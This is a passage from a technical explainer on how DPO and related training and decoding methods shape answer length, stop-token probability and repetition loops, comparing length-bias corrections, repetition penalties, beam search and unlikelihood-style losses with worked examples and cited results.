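| ChainPrune, 7B | AMC 2023 | −30% | +0.8 | −23% | +3.5 |

Three of the five models lost accuracy on AIME. The evidence is weak because the test has only 30 problems and the loss in the first row is just one problem. The token figures in the last two rows cover only correct answers, so they are not directly comparable with those in the other rows.

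### Why the pairs undervalue checking

Lower accuracy on hard problems would not be surprising, because choosing only among correct answers hides the benefit of extra work. Suppose a model solves a hard problem half the time without checking its work. Checking repairs 30% of its errors, which raises its accuracy to 65%. A developer samples five answers with a check and five without, and the unchecked ones are shorter.

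At least one of those five unchecked answers is right 97% of the time, and the shortest correct answer is then an unchecked one. DPO then learns from a pair in which checking appears only to add length. The correctness filter has removed from the data the short answers that were wrong because they weren't checked.

Using only problems that the model always solves avoids most of this bias. The problem in the example would almost never qualify, since all 16 samples would have to be correct. On problems that qualify, checking rarely changes the result, so it is reasonable to prefer answers that skip it. But the training can still affect answers to other problems. LCPO trained only on problems the model always solved, yet it shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME answers by 49%, almost as much as its answers to school problems.

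A loop pair carries no such risk, because no task needs a loop. The best answer length, however, depends on the problem and the model. When Su and colleagues ranked the ten answers to each question by length, one of the two models was most accurate with its second-shortest answers on MATH and its fourth-shortest on GSM8K. The other was most accurate with its shortest answers on MATH. *OpenThoughts* (2025) likewise found that taking the shortest of several answers often beats taking the longest, but is not always the best choice.

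DPO has no target length. If a developer samples new answers after training and builds new pairs, the 400-token answer chosen in the first round may be rejected in the second. Each round can look like progress if the developer tracks only average length. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance how much accuracy on hard problems to give up for shorter answers, and stop training when accuracy has dropped by that amount.

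### Too much content or a missed stop

An ordinary chat answer can be overlong because the model continues after answering, as in the chatty Canberra reply, or because it includes too much before the answer: "After federation in 1901, both Sydney and Melbourne wanted to be the capital, so Australia built a new city, Canberra." Raising the probability of EOS cannot fix this second reply, because it doesn't give the answer until the last word.

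In *Boundary Suppression Asymmetry in Post-trained Assistants*, Han (2026) trained two versions of a small Qwen model, one to answer directly and the other to avoid saying too little by adding context and help. When prompts told them to cover only the current request, the direct version's answers averaged 22 Chinese characters and the helpful version's averaged 40. The helpful version had also been trained on longer answers, so it may partly have copied their length.

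Han compared three kinds of supervision. The first covered only the opening part of each answer, the second added the true EOS token, and the third added the closing passage. Supervising EOS made outputs shorter, but supervising the closing passage shortened them further, so a weak EOS signal cannot fully explain the excess length. This result alone does not prove that the model plans too much content, because a closing passage also provides more tokens to learn from.

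Han found more direct evidence by asking the helpful version of a second model, SmolLM2, to edit its answers. Asking it to keep the same information but use fewer words reduced them from 337 to 252 characters, while asking it to remove content reduced them to 118. Most of the excess length therefore came from extra content rather than wordy phrasing.

Han also labelled 80 answers from the Qwen versions by type of fault:

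| Prompts | Too much content before the answer was sufficient | Continued after a sufficient answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 24% |
| "Cover only this request" | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| "Do not add unrequested help" | 2.5% | 35% |

A further 10% of all answers had both faults. The balance between the two faults depends on the request, so a developer should read some overlong answers before building pairs. If the model continues after finishing, the developer can cut the answer where it should have ended, as with a repetitive answer. If the model includes too much from the start, the pair needs two separately written answers that differ in content. Pairing the shortest answer with the longest meets this need, but the two also differ in wording and order, which gives DPO more irrelevant differences to learn from.

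Correctness is harder to check here than in mathematics. One option is to list the points that each answer must contain and choose the shortest answer that includes them all. Without such a list, the chosen answer may be short because it leaves out a necessary warning or condition.

Preference training can also overcorrect. When Han trained the helpful Qwen version further on pairs that favoured minimal answers, its average answer to prompts asking it to cover only the question fell from 40 characters to 13, below the direct version's 22. This test used only 12 prompts, and the reduction in SmolLM2 was smaller, from 226 to 165. Training a minimal version back towards the direct one worked less reliably. It is therefore safer to shorten answers gradually and keep earlier checkpoints than to train for the shortest possible answer and try to restore missing content later.

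## How DPO can itself lengthen outputs or weaken stopping

DPO usually lengthens answers when trained on ordinary preference data, because people and automated judges tend to choose slightly longer answers and training amplifies the difference. It shortens answers when developers deliberately reject the long ones. DPO can also lower the probability of the EOS token, or of the chosen response, even when the training loss is low.

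### How a small preference for length grows

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small open model, Pythia 2.8B, on two sets of human comparisons. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue set, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average, far outside the range of the data. In one dialogue run, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. GPT-4's ratings peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer.

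One reason is that a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

If training raises the log-probability of every chosen token by 0.01, the total log-probability of a 100-token response rises by 1 and that of a 300-token response by 3. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO therefore overrates long chosen responses and underrates short ones. A larger margin over the rejected response also makes a pair lose its influence on training sooner, which works against this effect, but until then a long response contributes more tokens to every update.

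The sum probably does not fully explain the length bias. Park and colleagues treated β times the log-ratio as a reward and checked how it varied with length. Reward had little or no relationship to length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the trained models' own answers. The bias was strongest in text that the preference pairs did not cover, so balancing the lengths in a dataset may not remove it.

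Their remedy, R-DPO, charges a penalty α for each token. Carrying that penalty through the DPO derivation adds one term to the margin:

$$m_{\text{R-DPO}}=m+\alpha\big(|y^+|-|y^-|\big)$$

A pair with a longer chosen response then starts with a positive margin, so it has less influence on training. With α = 0.01, the starting weight σ(−m) drops from 0.50 to 0.27 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. Some R-DPO models trained at a low β matched the answer length of DPO models trained at β = 0.5, with win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries.

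R-DPO's added term is less helpful when the rejected answer is a loop. If the loop is 1,000 tokens longer than the chosen answer, the margin starts at −10, and the pair keeps most of its weight until training has offset that amount. R-DPO would therefore push most strongly for short outputs in pairs that already favour them.

Lu and colleagues' method, SamPO, compares equal numbers of tokens. It draws random positions S⁺ and S⁻ from the two responses, as many from each as the shorter one contains:

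$$m_{\text{SamPO}}=\beta\left[\sum_{t\in S^+}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+_t)}-\sum_{t\in S^-}\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-_t)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-_t)}\right],\qquad |S^+|=|S^-|=\min\big(|y^+|,|y^-|\big)$$

On Tulu-2-13B, DPO lengthened answers from 262 to 372 tokens and scored 15.0 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. SamPO limited them to 339 tokens and scored 17.6. R-DPO kept them at 250 tokens but scored 13.4.

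SamPO's random sampling is poorly suited to long loops. In the Canberra pair, the chosen response has eight tokens, while a rejected response of 17 copies has 119. SamPO would keep the whole chosen response, including EOS, but would include the word that starts the second copy only 7% of the time.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, instead keep every token up to the length of the shorter response and discount the rest. Their method, LD-DPO, replaces each log-probability with

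$$\log\hat p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t\le T_m}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\kappa\sum_{t>T_m}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

T_m is the length of the shorter response, and κ lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 1, LD-DPO is ordinary DPO, and at κ = 0 it gives no weight to tokens past T_m. The first token of an unwanted second copy always keeps its full weight, so in theory LD-DPO is the better match for loops. With κ = 0.5, the first push on the stopping probability from the 17-copy pair would be 2.5, compared with 4.0 under DPO.

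Liu, Bai and colleagues trained six models on UltraFeedback and measured the mean number of tokens per answer on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, fine-tuned from base | 220 | 266 | 198 | 259 | 208 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 452 | 487 | 461 | 484 | 449 |
| Llama3-8B, fine-tuned from base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 200 | 144 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 368 | 308 |
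| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned from base | 173 | 204 | 168 | 187 | 155 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 373 | 437 | 365 | 399 | 356 |

DPO lengthened answers in all six cases, by 8% to 41%. LD-DPO undid the increase and had the best length-corrected score each time. It also had a tuning advantage, since ten values of κ were tried, while a single setting was listed for each competing method's length control.

DPO doesn't always lengthen outputs. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, it shortened Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers from 359 tokens to 321. Lu and colleagues also found that Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers on AlpacaEval 2 barely changed after training on UltraFeedback, going from 421 tokens to 422. The two groups must have generated or counted the answers differently, because their figures for the model before DPO are 95 tokens apart.

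Several later projects use length normalization instead. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, combines it with β = 5, as does the OLMo setup described in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026). Because length normalization divides by the response's length, β = 5 gives each token in a 50-token response the same multiplier as the usual β = 0.1 in ordinary DPO. In a 500-token response, the multiplier is the same as with β = 0.01.

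Correcting for length can reduce accuracy. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, found that ordinary DPO beat a length-regularized version, particularly in mathematics and coding. It suggests that the correction may weaken training on problems that need long answers. Developers can also rebalance the preference pairs towards shorter chosen responses, as *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes. In the same project, reinforcement learning with a reward model that favoured longer responses led to a worse problem, in which the model began generating extra questions and answering them.

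### When the rejected response is the long one

In preference pairs built to discourage repetition loops, the rejected response is nearly always longer than the chosen one, the reverse of the usual pattern in preference data. The model can then widen the margin between the two by lowering the probability of both, as long as the rejected response's probability falls proportionally more.

Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 600, and training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.1. The chosen log-ratio is −10 and the rejected one is −60. At β = 0.1, the margin is 5 and the loss is 0.007, which looks nearly perfect even though the chosen response has become 22,000 times less probable. With length normalization, both log-ratios would average −0.1 per token and the margin would stay at zero.

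Lu and colleagues tested this kind of imbalance by training Tulu-2-13B on each of two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. The SFT model had scored 37.2 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Training on longer chosen responses left the score at 37.9, while training on shorter ones reduced it to 6.0. Training with SamPO on the same shorter responses gave a score of 33.9. Lu and colleagues give no output lengths for these models, so the collapse could be early stopping or some other breakdown.

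Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor*, did measure length. The aim was to make a 0.6-billion-parameter model's Chinese essays sound less artificial, using another model's judgements as preference labels. The judge preferred the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs on which its two passes agreed. The prompts asked for about 300 characters:

| Training | Pairs | Median characters |
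|---|---|---|
| None | – | 237 |
| DPO | 89 | 151 |
| DPO | 240 | 75 |
| DPO, lengths within 30 characters | 90 | 121 |
| DPO with SFT term, weight 0.3 | 240 | 173 |
| DPO with SFT term, weight 0.1 | 240 | 156 |

The first DPO run eliminated measured repetition, and its model won 83% of blind comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Training with more preference pairs and more steps then cut the essays to a quarter of the requested length. Qian rejected that model without a blind test because it failed a length check set in advance.

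Length-matched pairs, the obvious control, did not work here. The matched run produced shorter essays than the unmatched run of about the same size. Qian attributes this to the judge favoring a conversational style, which tends to be brief, so the model could learn brevity through style. The added SFT term, −w log p(y⁺)/|y⁺|, recovered part of the length. At w = 0.3 it also erased the improvement in style, while at w = 0.1 the essays still won 77% of comparisons. These results come from one small model and one kind of essay.

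*One Byte, One Token* reports a similar failure in training against loops. By the third round, only 0.2% of samples were repetitive or ran to the output limit. But of 252 answers that were supposed to include reasoning, 211 had fewer than 60 characters of it, and the median was 28, compared with 136 and 210 in the first two rounds. The cause was a rule that chose the shortest clean answer, which favoured answers with almost no reasoning. The revised rule requires the chosen reasoning to be at least a quarter as long as the rejected reasoning and in the same language, and the total lengths of the two answers to be as close as possible.

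Rejecting long responses doesn't guarantee short ones either. An earlier attempt in the same project used DPO without a preceding round of fine-tuning. The share of bad samples fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but mean output length rose from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens, and accuracy on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. The loss already included length normalization and an SFT term, so those two remedies are not always enough.

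One possible reason, suggested by Liu, Bai and colleagues, is that making a long rejected response less likely does not by itself make a short chosen one more likely, since the probability can go to other long answers. When they discounted the extra tokens only in rejected responses, Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers were 351 tokens long instead of 393. Training on the pairs used to shorten reasoning did shorten outputs, but the chosen answer in those pairs was always the shorter one, whereas in UltraFeedback it is sometimes the longer one.

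SimPO's length-normalized loss can also overcorrect and make answers too short. In Lu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, the SimPO model's answers averaged 15 tokens. In one case, the preferred response in the data offered to supply some links, but the SimPO model replied only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred the SimPO model's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so the problem would not have been visible from the win rate alone.

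How to match the lengths of preferred and rejected responses depends on the fault. If the model gets stuck inside an unfinished list, the developer can pair a complete 300-token list with a looping one cut to 300 tokens. If the model repeats a finished answer, the looping response will always be longer than the clean one, but the developer can limit the difference by cutting the loop soon after the second copy begins. The developer can also include pairs in which a complete long answer is preferred to one that stops halfway, which discourages the model from producing EOS everywhere.

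### When the chosen response also loses probability

DPO rewards the difference between two log-ratios, so both can fall as long as the rejected one falls faster. Researchers call the fall in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement. Here is what it could look like after the first Canberra sentence:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| EOS | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "The", starting another copy | 0.70 | 0.07 |
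| "Many", starting an aside about Sydney | 0.10 | 0.83 |

The log-ratio is −0.69 for EOS and −2.30 for "The", a difference of 1.61 in favour of stopping. The pair counts as correctly ranked, but the model now stops half as often and rambles instead of repeating. The update at this position would by itself raise the probability of EOS, so the decline must come from updates at other positions or on other pairs, which change the same parameters. A long rejected response contributes many such updates.

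In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) reproduced displacement in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the training pairs. The probability of the chosen responses rose at first and then fell, while the probability of the two unseen responses rose. The effect was mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started out fairly probable, as on-policy samples do, which adds to the case for on-policy loops.

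Yan and colleagues explain the decline by differentiating the loss with respect to each response's probability. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss's slope with respect to it grows without limit, while the slope for the chosen response vanishes. However, training changes parameters rather than probabilities, and the DPO gradient gives both log-probabilities the same weight, so these slopes are easy to misread. A large margin shrinks that weight, and the pair then does almost nothing to restore the chosen response's probability if training has lowered it.

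Very easy pairs reach that state quickly. If each token in a rejected 1,000-token loop has a probability of 0.99, lowering each probability to 0.94 gives a log-ratio of about −50. At β = 0.1, even with the chosen response unchanged, the margin is 5 and the loss is again close to zero. Greedy decoding would still follow the loop at every step, because a token with a probability of 0.94 is the most likely one. A low loss on long loops is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

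Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, saw outputs break down during such training. They trained Qwen1.5-7B-Chat on pairs of mathematics solutions that differed only slightly. Both log-ratios fell while the margin grew. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and β of 0.02 or 0.04, the DPO model produced repeated tokens so often that they reported no score. They blame excessive punishment of the rejected response, and their method, MinorDPO, limits it:

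$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MinorDPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

MinorDPO penalizes a rejected response only while the model being trained gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. The method scored best on school mathematics problems in most settings and tolerated higher learning rates.

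Training reaches this limit very early for loops, because the reference model itself produces them. As soon as a loop becomes slightly less probable than before, the penalty disappears and only the push towards the chosen response remains. In the stop-or-repeat model, the first push is then 0.8 for any number of copies, compared with 1.0 for two copies and 4.0 for 17 under DPO. MinorDPO then behaves much like SFT on the chosen response. It is a sensible fallback if DPO produces garbled text, but it loses most of the training signal from the rejected loop.

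A developer can instead penalize drops in the chosen response's probability. DPOP, an earlier method that Xie and colleagues tested for comparison, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever that probability falls below its value under the reference model. DPOP prevented most of the damage, but models trained with it at the highest learning rate and lowest β also occasionally produced repeated tokens.

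An ordinary SFT term is simpler and always applies, but it also affects length. In Lu and colleagues' tests, adding one to DPO reduced Tulu-2-13B's answers from 372 tokens to 308. On the dialogue data, it cut Pythia's answers from 250 tokens to 41, which is shorter than the typical chosen response. The term pulls a model towards the lengths of the chosen responses, so those lengths need checking first.

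### What happens to the stop token

Displacement can also lower the probability of EOS. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to play the therapist in conversations with autistic children, then used DPO to stop them from agreeing with a child's mistakes. After a conversation and the complete reference reply, the models gave EOS a substantially lower probability after DPO than after SFT, and it stayed lower when they continued for 16 more tokens. Liu, Liu and Cohan had also found that EOS lost more probability than any other common token in DPO on general preference data.

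With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the starting model, the mean reply on the test conversations grew from 9.5 tokens after SFT to 17.8 after DPO. The share of replies with at least 30 tokens rose from 2.2% to 10.4%, and the share of repeated four-token sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. Ordinary length bias may account for some of these increases, because the chosen replies in the training pairs were 27% longer than the rejected ones.

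Their remedy, TD-DPO, changes the weights of tokens in the rejected response only. Tokens that differ from the chosen response count double, and tokens that both responses share count half. Replies came down to 7.8 tokens and repeated sequences to 0.3%, and the model agreed with mistakes less often than after DPO. Applying the same weights to other parts of the pair gave worse results:

| Where the weights apply | Mean tokens | Repeated four-token sequences |
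|---|---|---|
| Rejected response only | 7.8 | 0.3% |
| Both responses | 11.0 | 1.4% |
| Chosen response only | 17.2 | 5.3% |

The weighting of EOS may be part of the reason. If EOS counts as a shared token, the first version rewards stopping at full weight and penalizes it at half weight, while the last version does the reverse. The order of the results is consistent with this. But ordinary DPO weights the reward and the penalty equally and did almost as badly as the last version, so the weighting of EOS can't fully explain the results.

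*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta excluded special formatting tokens, including the ones that end a reply, from the DPO loss in both the chosen and the rejected responses. The developers had observed that counting these tokens could lead to repetition at the end of an answer or to abrupt stop tokens. They hypothesized that when a token appears in both responses, training tries to make it more and less likely at once. If the net effect made the stop token less likely, the model would run on, and if it made the token more likely, the model would stop too soon. The report gives no measurements with and without the mask.

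*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) also excludes EOS, because without this mask the model fell into endless repetition. The method reverses the preference in pairs where the rejected answer is factually correct. Most of the pairs were of this kind, so training lowered the probability of most chosen responses, including their endings. This is evidence that lowering the probability of EOS at the end of good answers causes loops, but ordinary DPO does not reverse its pairs.

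Masking has a drawback for a model that repeats finished answers. In the Canberra pair, the shared first sentence cancels, so once EOS is masked, the chosen response contributes nothing. Only the pressure against the second copy remains:

| Next token | Probability | Push with EOS counted | Push with EOS masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOS | 0.2 | +1 | +0.2 |
| "The", starting another copy | 0.7 | −1 | −0.3 |
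| "Many", starting an aside about Sydney | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |

With the mask, each alternative to repeating gains in proportion to the probability it already has. This is acceptable when EOS is the main alternative. But if EOS starts at 0.01 and "Many" at 0.29, their pushes are +0.01 and +0.29, and the model will mostly learn to ramble. Masking therefore removes the reward for stopping from models that give EOS a low probability, which are the ones that need it most.

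Meta's developers also added an SFT term on the chosen response with a weight of 0.2, partly to preserve formatting. If that term still counts EOS, it can more than make up for what the mask removes, depending on whether the software sums or averages the term over tokens. At s = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the chosen EOS contributes 0.04 to the first DPO update. A summed SFT term contributes 0.16, but an averaged one contributes 0.02 for the eight-token Canberra answer and only 0.0005 for a 300-token answer.

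The conflict that Meta's developers describe arises when both responses end in EOS, as they do in most general preference data. It doesn't arise when the rejected response is a loop stored without EOS. In a mixed dataset, the software can therefore mask EOS in pairs where both responses ended by themselves and keep it in pairs where the rejected one never stopped. Training on the general pairs then can't teach abrupt endings through EOS, and training on the loop pairs still rewards stopping after the first complete answer.

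## Other ways to stop repetition, compared with DPO

DPO changes the probabilities the model computes, and other training methods do the same with a different loss. Decoding methods change only how the software picks a token from those probabilities, so they need no access to the weights and a developer can turn them on for a single request. None of these methods makes up for a faulty EOS label, which a developer should fix first.

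### Penalties on repeated tokens

Most software for running models offers three penalties on tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the token's logit, however often the token has appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each appearance. A repetition penalty divides a positive logit by a number slightly above 1 and multiplies a negative logit by the same number.

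After the first Canberra sentence, "The" has already appeared and EOS has not. If their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, a presence penalty of 1.2 divides the odds of repeating by e^1.2, or 3.3, which raises s from 0.20 to 0.45. Sampling would stop more than twice as often, but greedy decoding would still begin a second copy unless the penalty exceeded log 4, or 1.39.

Chen and Wang prove that a fixed penalty can fail to end a loop. With top-p at 0.9, a token becomes the sole candidate once its probability reaches 0.9. A presence penalty of 2 raises that threshold only to 0.985, so a loop continues forever if all its tokens are more probable than that. A frequency penalty grows each time a token appears, but this also penalizes ordinary punctuation. After 15 full stops, a penalty of 0.5 per appearance makes another full stop about 1,800 times less likely relative to an unused token.

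Wang and colleagues tried the presence penalty on their banking application. On business rules, the model looped in 9 of 30 cases without the penalty and in none at a setting of 1.2. Compared with no penalty, human ratings of the rules were 2% higher at 1.2 but 5% lower at 2.0. The penalty did not fix the method calls or the diagrams. They do not explain why, but a diagram needs the same closing statement many times, and the penalty applies equally to necessary and surplus ones. DPO fixed all three tasks almost completely. On business rules, though, the penalty also left no loops, and it required no training.

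The repetition penalty is harder to set. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters the penalty's effect. At a setting of 1.2, for example, a logit of 20 falls by 3.3 and a logit of 5 by only 0.8. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), a setting of 1.2 removed loops but made 73% of outputs incoherent. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases and did not harm code. At 1.30, however, the penalty itself caused overlong outputs, and 22 of 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the length limit with increasingly broken syntax.

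### Penalties on repeated sequences

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would extend a copied sequence. Suppose the last M tokens also occurred earlier in the text, and a certain token followed them there. If M is at least 2, the default settings lower that token's logit by

$$0.8\times 1.75^{\,M-2}$$

DRY does nothing at the first Canberra boundary, because no text has repeated yet. In the second copy, it subtracts 0.8 from the logit of "of", 4.3 from "Canberra" and 7.5 from the full stop. The model is therefore likely to start repeating the sentence but finish it differently. DPO can make EOS more likely at the first boundary, before the model writes any unnecessary text.

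In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) compared these controls on three small models by measuring how often a new token extended a sequence of at least four tokens that had already appeared. This happened at 12.4% of steps without any control, 11.2% with a presence penalty, 9.7% with a frequency penalty, 8.3% with a repetition penalty and 6.5% with DRY. Blocking repeated n-grams outright lowered the rate to 4.3%. On Llama-3-70B, however, blocking reduced accuracy by more than ten points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, while DRY left scores roughly unchanged.

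Chen and Wang found that DRY did more harm in smaller models, lowering scores on two mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points. They also found that it misses some loops. To protect formatting, DRY does not match text across line breaks, colons, quotation marks or asterisks, so a loop of short lines never produces a long match. In free generation, all 199 loops that DRY failed to stop had at most seven tokens between such marks.

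Their remedy counts how often the same continuation has already occurred, regardless of formatting. Combined with DRY, it reduced loops in 1,800 structured outputs from 167 to 34, and none of those reached the limit. When it replaced DRY's rule, it preserved accuracy and one output reached the limit, but the model listed fewer new items.

Stopping a loop does not necessarily improve the answer. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), DRY cut the share of very long outputs that looped from 95–100% to 27–38%, but changed their judged quality by at most 0.2 points.

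### Beam search

Beam search develops several candidate responses at once and ranks them by total log-probability. In the stop-or-repeat model with s fixed at 0.2, one copy followed by EOS has a probability of 0.2, two copies 0.16 and three copies 0.13. The single copy is the most probable complete response, and beam search can keep it as a candidate, whereas greedy decoding never produces it.

Wang and colleagues ran their banking application in batches, with a beam of five responses. The setting that mattered most was early stopping, which ends the search as soon as five responses are complete:

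| Decoding | Batch runs | Runs with loops | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No beam search | 22 | 77.3% | 91.9 min |
| Beam search without early stopping | 10 | 60% | 73.5 min |
| Beam search with early stopping | 20 | 0% | 27.8 min |

The halving version of the stop-or-repeat model suggests why. In that version, an unfinished loop's probability stays at about 0.65, well above the 0.2 of the finished single copy. A search that continues until the unfinished text is less probable than the finished text would never end.

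The choice of response also depends on the scoring rule. Some software divides the total log-probability by the length of the response. With s fixed at 0.2, the single copy then scores −0.20 per token and five copies score −0.07, so the software would pick the five copies.

Beam search with five responses needed 62.5 GB of cache memory instead of 12.5 GB, which leaves less room for other requests. Wang and colleagues also report that it took 18.6% more processing time than a normal greedy run. That is inconsistent with their main test, where it took 27.8 minutes, about as long as a normal greedy run.

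These results cannot be compared directly with the DPO results, because a batch run covers 20 banking transactions and many calls to the model, while the DPO tests counted individual cases. Zero loops in 20 runs is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 14% of runs.

Beam search can increase repetition. When Welleck and colleagues had a model continue Wikipedia articles, 44% of four-token sequences were repeats under greedy decoding and 52% under beam search. The continuations had a fixed length, so there was no short, complete answer for the search to find. Beam search is more promising for tasks with a definite end, such as the banking tasks.

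### Detecting a loop and trying again

A program can monitor the output during generation, stop it after several repetitions, and retry. When the output doesn't repeat, the only added computation is the check. If the answer was already complete, the program can keep the first copy and discard the rest instead of retrying.

Otherwise, the new attempt has to differ from the first, because greedy decoding would normally produce the same loop again. It should also restart from before the first repetition. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem* points out that the next-best token inside a loop may have a probability of one in a million, so ordinary sampling will almost never pick it.

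Retries work well when each attempt has a good chance of avoiding a loop. If a prompt causes a loop 30% of the time, three independent attempts all fail in 2.7% of cases. If it causes one 90% of the time, they all fail in 73%, and training is the better option. Wang and colleagues leave real-time detection to future work, and none of the studies discussed here compares retries with DPO.

### Unlikelihood training and DITTO

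Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds a penalty for giving probability to unwanted tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=-\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

C_t is the set of unwanted tokens at position t. In the first version, it contains every earlier token except the correct next one. In the second, the model generates its own continuation, and a token counts as unwanted if it belongs to a repeated n-gram. On the test set, the first version reduced the share of four-token sequences that were repeats under greedy decoding from 44.2% to 28.3%. Another 1,500 updates that included the second version reduced it to 5.8%.

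Unlikelihood training lowers an unwanted token's logit in proportion to the token's probability p, while DPO lowers it in proportion to 1 − p. Unlikelihood training therefore has a much stronger effect in an established loop, where p is close to 1.

DPO is more precise than unlikelihood training at the first boundary. Suppose EOS has a probability of 0.2, "The" 0.7 and "Many" 0.1. Penalizing "The" with unlikelihood raises the logit of EOS by 0.47 and that of "Many" by 0.23, because the alternatives gain in proportion to their probabilities. DPO on the Canberra preference pair raises only the logit of EOS.

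Unlikelihood also needs no clean response to the same prompt, so it can learn from prompts on which the model always loops.

Three years later, Xu and colleagues proposed DITTO, which trains on sentences that a program has repeated many times. For each token, let pₙ be its probability in copy n and pₙ₋₁ the probability of the same token in the previous copy, which the update treats as fixed. The loss is

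$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DITTO}}=-\log\big(1-|p_n-\lambda p_{n-1}|\big)$$

With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when each token is half as probable as in the previous copy. This reverses the self-reinforcement that makes loops persist. After DITTO training, the probability of a repeated sentence fell rapidly with each copy, whereas after unlikelihood training it still rose.

DITTO reduced repeated four-token sequences from 44.2% to 22.0% and repeated sentences from 14.5% to 2.9%. Unlikelihood training reduced both more, to 7.6% and 0.05%, but its continuations were often irrelevant to the opening text. Human raters preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons.

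Neither paper compares its method with DPO, which came later. Their main tests also used continuations of a fixed length, which cannot show whether a model would end its answer on time.

### TA-OPSD: learning to stop and to continue

TA-OPSD, a November 2026 method by He and colleagues, directly addresses stopping on mathematics problems. It adds two terms to the loss of on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the student learns from a frozen copy of itself that can see the reference solution.

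They added the first because the student sometimes stopped too early. In the 210 problems that the student got wrong and the teacher solved, the student's answer was the shorter one 44% of the time. The teacher could correct over a third of those short answers by continuing them, but only the teacher had seen the solution, so the student might not have managed this alone.

The stop/continue loss adds up the probabilities of all stop tokens at each position. If the total is p for the student and q for the teacher, the loss is

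$$\ell_{\text{SC}}=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

The loss is zero when the student's probability of stopping, p, equals the teacher's, q. Otherwise, it pushes the student's logit for stopping by q − p. If the student gives stopping a probability of 0.2 after a finished answer and the teacher gives it 0.9, the loss pushes the logit up by 0.7. If the student gives it 0.4 partway through a calculation and the teacher gives it 0.05, the loss pushes the logit down by 0.35. A DPO pair for repetition trains the model only to stop after a finished answer.

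The second term is an unlikelihood loss on loops that the model generated itself. Before training, the model answers extra problems, and a program searches its answers for text that occurs at least three times. During training, the model takes as input the problem and its own output up to the third occurrence, and the loss penalizes the tokens of that occurrence. The loss does not apply to the first two occurrences because a solution may need to state an equation twice. The penalized passages averaged 33 tokens and excluded stop tokens.

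He and colleagues tested each term on Qwen3-1.7B with three sets of competition problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Outputs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| OPSD | 22.99% | 7.55% |
| OPSD with stop/continue loss | 26.34% | 6.46% |
| OPSD with repetition penalty | 23.66% | 2.92% |
| TA-OPSD, with both | 27.82% | 4.77% |

The repetition penalty alone was best at preventing outputs from reaching the length limit, but it improved accuracy by less than a point. Adding the stop/continue loss raised accuracy by another four points but undid part of the reduction in outputs that reached the limit, presumably because this loss also encourages the model to keep working.

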